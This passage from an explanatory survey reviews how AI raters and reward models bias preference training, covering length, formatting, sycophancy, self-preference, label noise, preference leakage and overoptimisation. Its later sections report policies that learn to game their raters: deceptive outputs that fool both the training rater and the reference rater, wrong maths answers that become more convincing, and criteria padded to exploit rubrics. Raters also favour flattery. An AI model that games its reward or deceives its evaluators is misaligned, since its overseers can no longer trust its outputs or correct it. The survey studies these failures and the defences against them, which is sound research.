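| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five raters chose the uncut answer at least 88% of the time, so even those that tended to reject padding could recognise a more complete answer. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by a net six verdicts out of 50, which might be chance. The 2026 raters give better evidence that a rater can be biased against length. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five of them switched to the other answer often enough to count as biased, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured padding. This may not be a fault, because the two answers in each pair were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity, which padding reduces. Nobody asked people whether the padded answer was still the better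 one.

The same experiments also exposed a weakness in earlier tests. CALM, the benchmark that Lukassen and colleagues adapted, adds padding only to the worse answer, so a rater that marks down padding looks perfectly robust because its bias favours the correct verdict. Results can depend heavily on which answer is altered. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised the typical typed decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%.

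### Style and tone need a human comparison

A preference for lists or a warm tone is a bias only if it goes beyond what people want. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had three people vote on each of their edited pairs, with 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (here, flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and vagueness. The AI raters were four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork preference data, and three prompted language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

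The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The rate was above 50%, worse than chance, for jargon and vagueness. It was lowest for list formatting, at around 15%, even though the models chose the formatted answer 89.5% of the time. People liked the lists about as much as the models did, so most of that preference was not a bias.

For sycophancy, by contrast, the reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did. They still conflicted with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs, so the disagreements must have gone in both directions and largely cancelled. The headline figure of 39.4% therefore mixes random disagreement with systematic bias. A better measure of the systematic part is the gap between how often raters and people chose the answer with more of the feature, which averaged 20.5 percentage points. Unlike the reward models,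 the prompted language models systematically favored flattery, choosing the sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

People's taste in formatting seems to depend on the test. In Soumik's study, two annotators chose the markdown version only 57% of the time on 30 pairs, while four of the five AI raters chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to be conclusive, but the contrast with the list results suggests that a developer should collect human votes on the kinds of prompts the policy will receive.

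Emotional tone still sways the newest raters. Lukassen and colleagues used versions rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and found that the 2026 language models reacted to them no less than the older ones. When the better answer had the emotional tone, the typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. But some rewrites flipped almost every rater and others almost none, and the choice of item explained 90% of the variation among the language models. Some rewrites may simply have spoiled a good answer. The researchers did not have people check them, so the size of the tone bias is uncertain. (Raters that fail on the same items also cause trouble for filters based on agreement.)

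### Tracing the bias to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. A reward model trained on such labels can learn to treat the feature itself as a sign of quality.

Across the features, the average correlation with choices on the edited pairs was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The researchers conclude that training can turn a slight imbalance in the data into a much stronger preference.

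Jargon best fits the explanation that reward models learn their biases from the training labels. The labels slightly favoured jargon, and the reward models favoured it far more than people did. Vagueness fits poorly because its correlation with the labels in the training sample was about the same as with the fresh human votes, so the labels contained no obvious extra preference for vague answers that the reward models could have learned. The reward models may have learned this preference from something that tends to accompany vagueness, such as covering many points at once, or inherited it from the language models they were built on. The labels are a plausible source of bias for some features, but the evidence doesn't establish a single cause for all five.

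### Self-preference and real quality

A rater that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by comparing answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered the same 100 prompts. Two outside raters, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

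Each model then compared its own answers with matched answers from other models, judging each pair in both orders. A choice counted only if the model made it both times. As a baseline, the same model judged matched pairs written entirely by others, with one answer in each pair labeled the target. Self-preference is the rate at which the model chose its own answer minus the rate at which it chose the target.

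Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of matched pairs, about 31 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers, picking its own in only 19.3% of pairs, about 23 points below its baseline of 42.2%. Eight of the twenty models significantly favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers, and more capable models were not reliably fairer.

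The matching depends on the accuracy of the two raters that supplied the scores. Three experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic matching on 79.8% of pairs. That figure is respectable because the researchers chose difficult cases for this check. In the remaining pairs, though, one answer may have been better, and a model that correctly preferred its own better answer would look biased.

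Yang and colleagues' definition of the baseline doesn't support their further claim that subtracting it removes general preferences for a style. The baseline includes each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the target once, so a firm verdict counts in one of the two cases, whichever answer wins. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the model gives a firm verdict, and it doesn't measure which style the model prefers. A rater that prefers bulleted lists, and also writes them, would score high on self-preference even without recognising its own work.

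The distinction may matter little for a model that trains on its own ratings, since both mechanisms reinforce habits it already has. It matters more when a developer switches to a different rater, because related models may share preferences, a problem called preference leakage.

### Accuracy on hard judgements

In the tests so far, one answer was usually better, and a competent reader could see it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task on which experts often disagree. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark uses only labels in which they reported strong confidence, leaving 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of them, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

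On 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so even the best model's result is hard to distinguish from guessing, but it is clearly below the human estimate. One commenter on the *TASTE* forum post objected that people spent only roughly ten minutes per proposal, and that the model wrote little and could not search the web. More effort might raise both scores.

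If a rater's errors are random, 60% accuracy is the same as the 40% flip rate in the earlier calculation, so a developer needs about 25 times as many labels. Hard tasks also carry a risk of bias, because when a rater can barely detect the difference in quality, a small preference for tone or formatting may decide many of the verdicts.

High accuracy doesn't rule out bias either. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited human-labeled pairs in twelve ways to mislead the rater, for example by removing confident language from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. Two reward models were each about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but after the edits, 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 23.3% of the other's. For Prometheus 7B, a model built specifically for judging, the figure was 42.4%.

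These flip rates include some random changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong and 291 from wrong to correct, a net loss of about 2% of all pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from correct to wrong and 118 from wrong to correct, which is much stronger evidence of a systematic effect.

### What prompts, swaps and retraining can repair

Telling a rater to ignore a feature does not reliably work. Every prompt in the study by Lukassen and colleagues asked the rater to disregard order and length, but the typed decision models were still sensitive to order. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities works better. This removes position bias by design, because each answer appears once in each position. It also doubles the number of queries, and it changed the typed decision models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

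Soumik tested a stricter rule that records a tie whenever switching the order of the two answers changes the verdict. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary conversations with human labels, the rule raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other contains tempting distractions, it lowered accuracy for all five raters, including by 11 points for GPT-4o, because it turned correct verdicts into ties, which counted as mistakes. A developer building a training set could drop the tied pairs instead, which would lose data but wouldn't add wrong labels.

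A more elaborate prompt can raise an AI rater's agreement with people without reducing its bias. Soumik combined step-by-step reasoning with a scoring rubric and showed each pair of answers in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58% to 69.5%, but its markdown bias score also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered the markdown bias score to 0.49 and raised Claude's LLMBar accuracy from 74% to 87%. None of the methods reduced length bias in every model.

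To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had AI raters choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This lowered the measured bias by 31.5% on average.

Developers can also retrain the rater. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned reward models on the results. The average gap between the models' preferences and people's fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points, and conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Almost all of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness. Conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the reward models had not favoured those features more than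 people did, and retraining made them favour them too little.

Zhou and colleagues' retraining may have overcorrected too. They added rejected answers to the training data that combined subtle errors with attractive features such as citations or a confident tone. For a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, misleading edits then overturned 12.2% of correct verdicts, compared with 33.3% after conventional training, and scores on general benchmarks rose or fell slightly. But the new model was 75.5% accurate on the original pairs and 80.5% accurate on the edited ones. Features unrelated to quality shouldn't improve accuracy. Most of the edits added the feature to the worse answer, so the model had most likely learned to count it against an answer. A policy trained with such a rater might learn to avoid citations or confident statements even where people want them.

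### How far human labels can serve as a yardstick

These comparisons assume that people's choices are stable enough to measure a rater against. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often aren't. People asked about something they have no opinion on still give an answer, which they may build from whatever the wording brings to mind.

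In one public dataset, the same person rated an identical exchange ("Hello", followed by a greeting and an offer of help) 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

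Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, so these inconsistencies would not average out as random errors would. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, but this doesn't show that the new verdicts are right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity could come from the scale itself. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one of two answers is clearly better.

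Unreliable human labels affect some measurements of AI raters more than others. Testing whether a rater changes its choice when the order of the responses is swapped requires no human labels. The 39.4% rate of conflict with human majorities is more affected, because even a perfect rater would sometimes disagree with a majority that might change if the vote were repeated. Random voting errors would inflate that rate, but they can't explain why jargon, vagueness and the other features had a positive average correlation with the reward models' choices and a negative one with people's, because random errors pull a correlation towards zero without changing its sign.

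Human votes near 50% are the hardest to interpret. People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, which could mean that they were indifferent, that they disagreed with one another, or that many were guessing. Asking the same people some of the questions again would help distinguish these explanations. Baig and colleagues' method of discussion and confidence filtering can also produce more certain labels, but it excludes cases where experts are unsure.

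### From a biased verdict to a biased policy

A developer can't tell from even a precise measurement of a rater's bias whether the bias will reach a trained model. Lukassen and colleagues count a rater as biased only if a feature clearly changes more than 5 verdicts in 100. That is a reasonable threshold for an evaluation, but in the earlier example, a 55% preference for long answers, only 5 points from neutral, led to 88% long answers under a weak penalty. Counting verdicts also misses changes in probability that are too small to change the verdict. On 19 to 24% of prompts, a citation, a claimed majority, an emotional tone or a change of order shifted the typical typed decision model's probability by more than 0.10 but left its verdict the same. Those shifts would enter the training data if the developer used soft labels or live scores.

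A large measured bias can also be harmless. The policy may almost never write padded or overly emotional answers like those a researcher constructed for the test, so training would have little to reinforce. To find out, researchers have to train one policy on the rater's labels and another on different labels, then compare what the two policies write.

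## Experiments that train a model once on AI-labelled pairs

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how bad labels affect a policy by deliberately corrupting some of them. They used T5-Large, a small language model, on Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs, and a much larger reward model supplied the correct label for each pair. The researchers then corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels, trained the small model on them with DPO, and used the same reward model to compare its answers with the starting model's.

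When the error rate was below about 30%, raising it by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time. Training made the model worse only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. These results fit the earlier flip formula, under which a preference keeps its direction until half the labels are wrong.

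Gao and colleagues also tried labels that were wrong mostly on close pairs, and labels based on scores with random noise added. All three kinds did similar harm at the same error rate, from which the researchers concluded that the rate of errors matters more than the type. But none of the three favoured any feature of the answers, so the experiment compared only different kinds of random error.

Later experiments found less tolerance of flipped labels. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), the win rate of ordinary DPO on GSM8K school maths problems fell from 58.7% with clean labels to 56.2% with 10% flipped, 47.6% with 20% and 42.1% with 30%. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) tested training losses designed for noisy labels on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With 30% of the labels flipped, models trained with four of these losses won only 27 to 39% of comparisons against a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels.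 Models trained with two methods that filter or correct suspicious labels won 57% and 62%. The test had only 80 questions.

### Random flips against biased ones

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random and systematic errors in *Learning Where It Matters*. They flipped labels in Anthropic's public preference data, either at random or in a way that favoured shorter answers, and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the altered data. The table shows how often the model trained with ordinary DPO ranked held-out pairs correctly, based on the scores implied by its probabilities.

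| Labels flipped | Random flips | Flips favouring short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

A 10% rate of biased flips did more damage than a 40% rate of random ones. It removed most of what the policy had learned, since guessing would score 50%. The right-hand column doesn't fall steadily, which suggests that single results vary by a few points, but the gap at 10% is much larger than that. Dr.DPO, a loss designed to resist noise, did worse than ordinary DPO once the rate of length-dependent flips reached 20%. The experiment measured only ranking, so it doesn't show whether the policy's own answers became shorter.

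### A rater that chose shorter essays

In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) aimed to make a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters write Chinese essays that sound less like AI text. The model wrote eight versions of an essay for each of 32 prompts, and another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, judged 382 pairs of versions in both orders. Qian kept only the 307 pairs on which the two verdicts agreed. In 68% of those pairs, the chosen essay was the shorter one.

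After a first DPO run on 89 pairs, the rater preferred the new essays to the starting model's in 83% of held-out comparisons (counting ties as half), and the starting model's repetition disappeared. But the median essay shrank from 237 characters to 151, although the prompt had asked for about 300. A second run on 240 pairs cut the median to 75. The additional labels didn't average out the preference for short essays, but they may not have caused the further drop, because the second run also trained for more steps.

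Qian retrained on 90 pairs in which the two essays differed by at most 30 characters, but the median length still fell, to 170 characters according to the paper's text or 121 according to its table. Qian attributes the drop to the conversational style the labels rewarded, which tends to be brief. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen essay helped. With a small weight on this term, the median was 213 or 156 characters, again depending on the measurement, and the rater still preferred the new essays 77% of the time. A larger weight restored more of the length but lost the gain in style.

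Qian blames the rater's preference for short text. That is plausible, but no run used labels from people or from a different rater. The shorter essay may also have been the better one in many pairs, since the starting model tended to repeat itself. If so, some of the 68% was good judgement, and the policy learned brevity because brevity went together with quality. (A 75-character essay is a failure either way.)

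### A feature can spread against the rater's own preference

*Alignment Tampering* tests that second explanation with a feature that the rater demonstrably did not favour. The researchers fine-tuned a starting model built on Qwen2.5-7B so that, on some prompts, its good answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its bad answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. The top and bottom answers to each prompt became the chosen and rejected answers in a training pair.

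To check the rater, GPT-4.1, the researchers showed it pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which used the word. It preferred the answer without the word 79.4% of the time.

The training labels nevertheless favoured the word. Only the chosen answer contained it in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When just one answer had the word, that answer therefore won 99.7% of the time. Nearly all of these labels could be correct, because the answers with the word really were better. But a preference label doesn't record the reason for the choice, so these labels give a reward model little evidence of whether an answer was chosen for its helpful content or for the word.

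The reward model learned to give higher scores for both. On new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with the word higher 76.9% of the time, even though the rater whose labels it was trained on had chosen the version without the word about four times in five.

Training on these preferences raised the share of answers containing the word from 19.4% to nearly 100%, both with reinforcement learning (under a very weak penalty, $\beta=0.001$) and with DPO. Best-of-16 selection, which leaves the model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of sixteen sampled answers, raised the share from 20% to 60%. In every case, GPT-4.1's rating of overall quality also rose.

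Human labels would probably not have prevented any of this. The researchers paid 20 people to pick the best and worst of the four answers on 1,000 prompts, and dropped seven prompts on which someone had picked the same answer as both best and worst. In 36.05% of the remaining 993, the best answer contained the word and the worst didn't, while the reverse was true in 1.31%. The researchers didn't train a model on these choices, but the pattern is very close to the one in the AI labels.

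Unbiased reward models didn't help either. Four public reward models that had never seen the seeded model's answers scored the marked version higher in only 13 to 30% of pairs with similar content. But when the researchers used them to select among the seeded model's answers, the word became more common, because the answers containing it were better.

The most informative control changed the starting model instead of the rater. The researchers built a version whose answers were about equally good with and without the word. Best-of-16 selection then no longer made the word more common, and the labels slightly favoured answers without it. The word appeared only in the chosen answer in 5.74% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 9.21%. In another version, answers with the word were slightly better, and the share of answers containing it still rose from 11.0% to 33.2%. The growth therefore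 depended on the link between the word and quality. This agrees with Shapira and colleagues' rule, which depends on how answers with the feature score, whatever the reason.

Labels from the seeded model can also affect a policy that has no such link. The researchers fitted reward models to the seeded model's pairs and used them to train Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, which they had fine-tuned only on ordinary chat data. The word's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in the Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the Llama model. These increases are much smaller, and the researchers checked for a pre-existing link with best-of-N selection rather than a parallel training run on clean labels, so the 4-point rise in particular might have another cause.

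The researchers tried three designs meant to make reward models more robust. Two held the word's share to 59% and 67% in reinforcement learning, but the policy's answers also improved much less. This trade-off is hard to avoid when nearly every good answer in the data contains the word. The labels lacked pairs in which the better answer was not the one with the word. Bharadwaj and colleagues supplied pairs like these by adding unwanted features to rejected answers.

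The seeded model is highly artificial. The researchers trained it to write unhelpful or harmful answers without the word, so the gap in quality in the main experiments was far wider than a developer would normally see. The version with the weaker link is more realistic, but the researchers built that link too. They say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces such links.

### Pairs that always come from the same two models

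One published shortcut does create a link between style and labels without anyone planning it. The developer skips the rater, takes every chosen answer from a large model and every rejected one from a smaller model of the same family, and relies on the large model being better on average. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that any difference in style between the two models then predicts the label. If the large model uses a feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the small one in a share $p_r$, someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

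$$\frac12+\frac12\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

For example, if the large model uses bulleted lists in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time. Adding more prompts doesn't change this. The same arithmetic applies to an AI rater that almost always prefers one of two models.

Curci and colleagues trained a small open model, OLMo2-1B, on both kinds of data. The original dataset, with answers from many models and labels from an AI rater, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Datasets built from a single pair of models changed the score by −0.14 points on average. The two kinds of data differ in the number of models and in the use of a rater, so this comparison alone can't show which one mattered. In a further test with more models but labels still based on size, most of the trained policies recovered part of the loss. Variety among the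 answers therefore seems to help even without a rater. The benchmarks don't measure which stylistic habits the policies picked up.

A model may pick up a rater's preference even when the answers it trains on don't visibly express it. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that labels alone could pass an irrelevant preference to a neutral model. The effect was uneven, and it became unreliable when the rater gave ordinary written verdicts.

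### Preference leakage

A policy that has absorbed a rater's habits may also get better marks from that rater later. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied this with one model supplying training data and another, the rater, evaluating the result. They consider three ways in which the two can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One descends from the other, either by fine-tuning or by training on its outputs.
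- They belong to the same family, such as GPT or Gemini.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, and the three large models then compared these students with one another. Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that rater $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ simplifies to

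$$\frac12\left[\frac{W(i,i)-W(i,j)}{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}+\frac{W(j,j)-W(j,i)}{W(j,j)+W(j,i)}\right]$$

If each rater gives its own student a 60% win rate while the other rater gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

Results depended heavily on the pair of raters. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score over two benchmarks was 23.6% with Mistral-7B as the student and 27.9% with Qwen2.5-14B. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1% and 1.7%. A score near zero means that the two raters gave the students similar win rates. The raters could still be biased, since both could favour the same student to the same degree.

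These high scores come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the student imitates whole answers rather than learning from preference labels. Li and colleagues tested preference training separately. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human-written answers, had it write two answers to each prompt, and asked GPT-4o or Gemini to pick the better one for DPO. The table compares the results for Mistral-7B, with GPT and Gemini models as raters.

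| What the student learned from | Relation between its source and the rater | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | Same model | 23.6% |
| Whole answers | Source had trained on the rater's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Whole answers | Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Whole answers | Same family, older series | 2.8% |
| Preference labels (DPO) | Same model | 5.2% |

A score of 5.2% corresponds to a split of about 53 to 47. Labels leak less, probably because a written answer exposes the student to the other model's full phrasing and layout, while a label only shows which of the student's own two answers was preferred. The DPO figure comes from one student and one pair of raters, so its exact size is uncertain.

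The raters don't seem to favour their students by recognising them. The three large models did little better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers. A small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain recognisable traits. Some of these traits were stylistic. In a repeat with a newer Gemini rater, using a third model to rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. This drop may overstate the role of style, because rewriting also makes the students' answers more alike in other ways.

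The leakage score measures how much a rater favours a student, which can increase without the student's answers getting worse for people. The immediate danger is that developers overestimate how much training has helped. Qian's 83% win rate, for instance, came from the same model that had labelled the training pairs. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, rated every candidate and judged the final benchmark. The researchers therefore treat their policy's 70.18% win rate against an older GPT-4 as evidence of what GPT-4o prefers, not of general quality.

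## Experiments that train a model against an AI rater's live scores

A stored batch of labels contains only the rater's mistakes on the answers in that batch. With live scoring, the policy keeps writing new answers, so training can find rater errors that no earlier sample contained.

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, often eight, and the algorithm compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the others:

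$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose the rater rejects seven answers (score 0) and wrongly accepts the eighth (score 1). The accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 and each of the others gets −0.35, so a single mistake can strongly influence training.

Researchers can recognise exploitation when the training rater's score rises while accuracy falls, or while the score from a stronger rater not used in training falls. They call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

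### A rise followed by a fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that many later studies copy. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from these labels and then scored the policy during training. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the large model's score followed

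$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the small model's errors reduce it. The score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline. A KL penalty acted like stopping early, leaving the policy at an earlier point on the same curve, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

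Random error alone would not normally produce such a fall. If the rater's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then each extra point of rater score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true score. With equal variances, half of every gain is real, so training is wasteful but still helps. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have had some other distribution or that another kind of error was at work.

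The number of labels also limits how far training is worth pushing. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model with normally distributed true scores, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Going from a thousand labels to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the achievable gain by at most about 41%. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. The same model supplied the labels and measured the result in those experiments, so the limit comes from scarce labels, and a biased rater would add its own errors.

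Training on stored pairs doesn't entirely avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fit the results of DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

### Similar test agreement, very different policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied this design to language-model raters. Their reference rater was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. Some of these raters gave a score immediately, while others had learned to imitate the reference rater's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Each rater then scored the answers of three policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B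 and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 training steps.

The policies exploited every non-reasoning rater. Most eventually received the top score of 9 from the rater they were trained against, while their scores from the reference rater rose and then fell. A larger training rater made the reference scores peak higher and fall later, but neither it nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning raters, the reference rater's scores kept climbing, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read about 100 of the Llama policy's outputs, they found that it consistently misled the raters instead of doing what the user had asked. The policy also scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5, on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers with a baseline. Rewriting the reference rater's instructions to counter the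 deception did not stop it from working.

The table shows each rater's agreement with the reference rater on a fixed test set (Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect agreement) and what happened in training.

| Training rater | Agreement | Reference rater's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by the reference rater | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
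| 4B, imitates the reference rater's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitates the reference rater's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, learned to reason without imitation | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, learned to reason without imitation | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |

The test results predicted almost none of these differences. The 14B rater with rubrics agreed with the reference rater slightly more than the 8B reasoning rater did, yet training against the two had opposite results. One likely reason is that the test answers came from the same pool as the raters' training data, while the policies' answers did not.

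The signature of exploitation was also missing in the runs with the most deceptive policy, because that policy fooled the reference rater too. This may be because the training rater had learned to imitate the reference rater's reasoning and so probably shared its weaknesses. Policies trained against raters that had not imitated the reference rater's reasoning fooled only the training rater.

### Stronger raters and incomplete instructions

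A panel of raters from different companies is harder to fool than a single reference rater. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the training of a Qwen2.5-7B policy on medical and scientific questions. The training rater marked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the rater's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

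With GPT-4o-mini as the training rater, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In this case, agreement with the panel before training did predict the better rater. GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, compared with 92% for gpt-oss-120b. That difference is much wider than among most of the raters in the table above.

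But a rater can apply its instructions correctly and still reward worse answers. The panel preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the starting model on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. It rated the trained policy's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in an answer, and little was for avoiding errors or padding. Some of the panel's preference for the starting model may reflect the bias against padding that recent raters have shown in static tests, but this would not explain the lower accuracy ratings.

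### Wrong answers that convince other raters

Researchers can check a policy's answers to maths problems against known solutions, so they don't need a stronger rater. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a Qwen3-4B model judge its own answers to school maths problems and trained it with DPO on the verdicts. The model wrote new answers for each of two rounds, though this is not quite live scoring. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the model's acceptance rate and its accuracy didn't widen.

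Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without working through the problem, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. When the model could reason step by step, it was right about 84% of the time, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was under 9 percentage points.

Raters from other families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, but they already accepted many before it. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%.

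Changing the rating procedure helped far more than changing the rater. The rater accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when Zhou only told it to recompute the result, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. This procedure works only if the rater can solve the problem and a program can compare the two answers. In this experiment, the rater could solve about 93% of the problems that the policy had got wrong.

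### Training a critic alongside the policy

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can protect a rater that is weaker than the policy. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model working on competition mathematics, and the rater was a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

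In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the rater voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The share of favourable votes, $r$, was the reward. In the debate version, the same model also wrote a short critique of the solution, which the rater read before voting. The reward for the critique was $1-r$, so it was higher when fewer votes favoured the solution. Training updated the model in both roles.

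Without the critic, the rater became steadily worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the rater's accuracy remained stable for much longer. The model's peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% with the critic and 77.3% with true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and true answers. The model's accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer who has no true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

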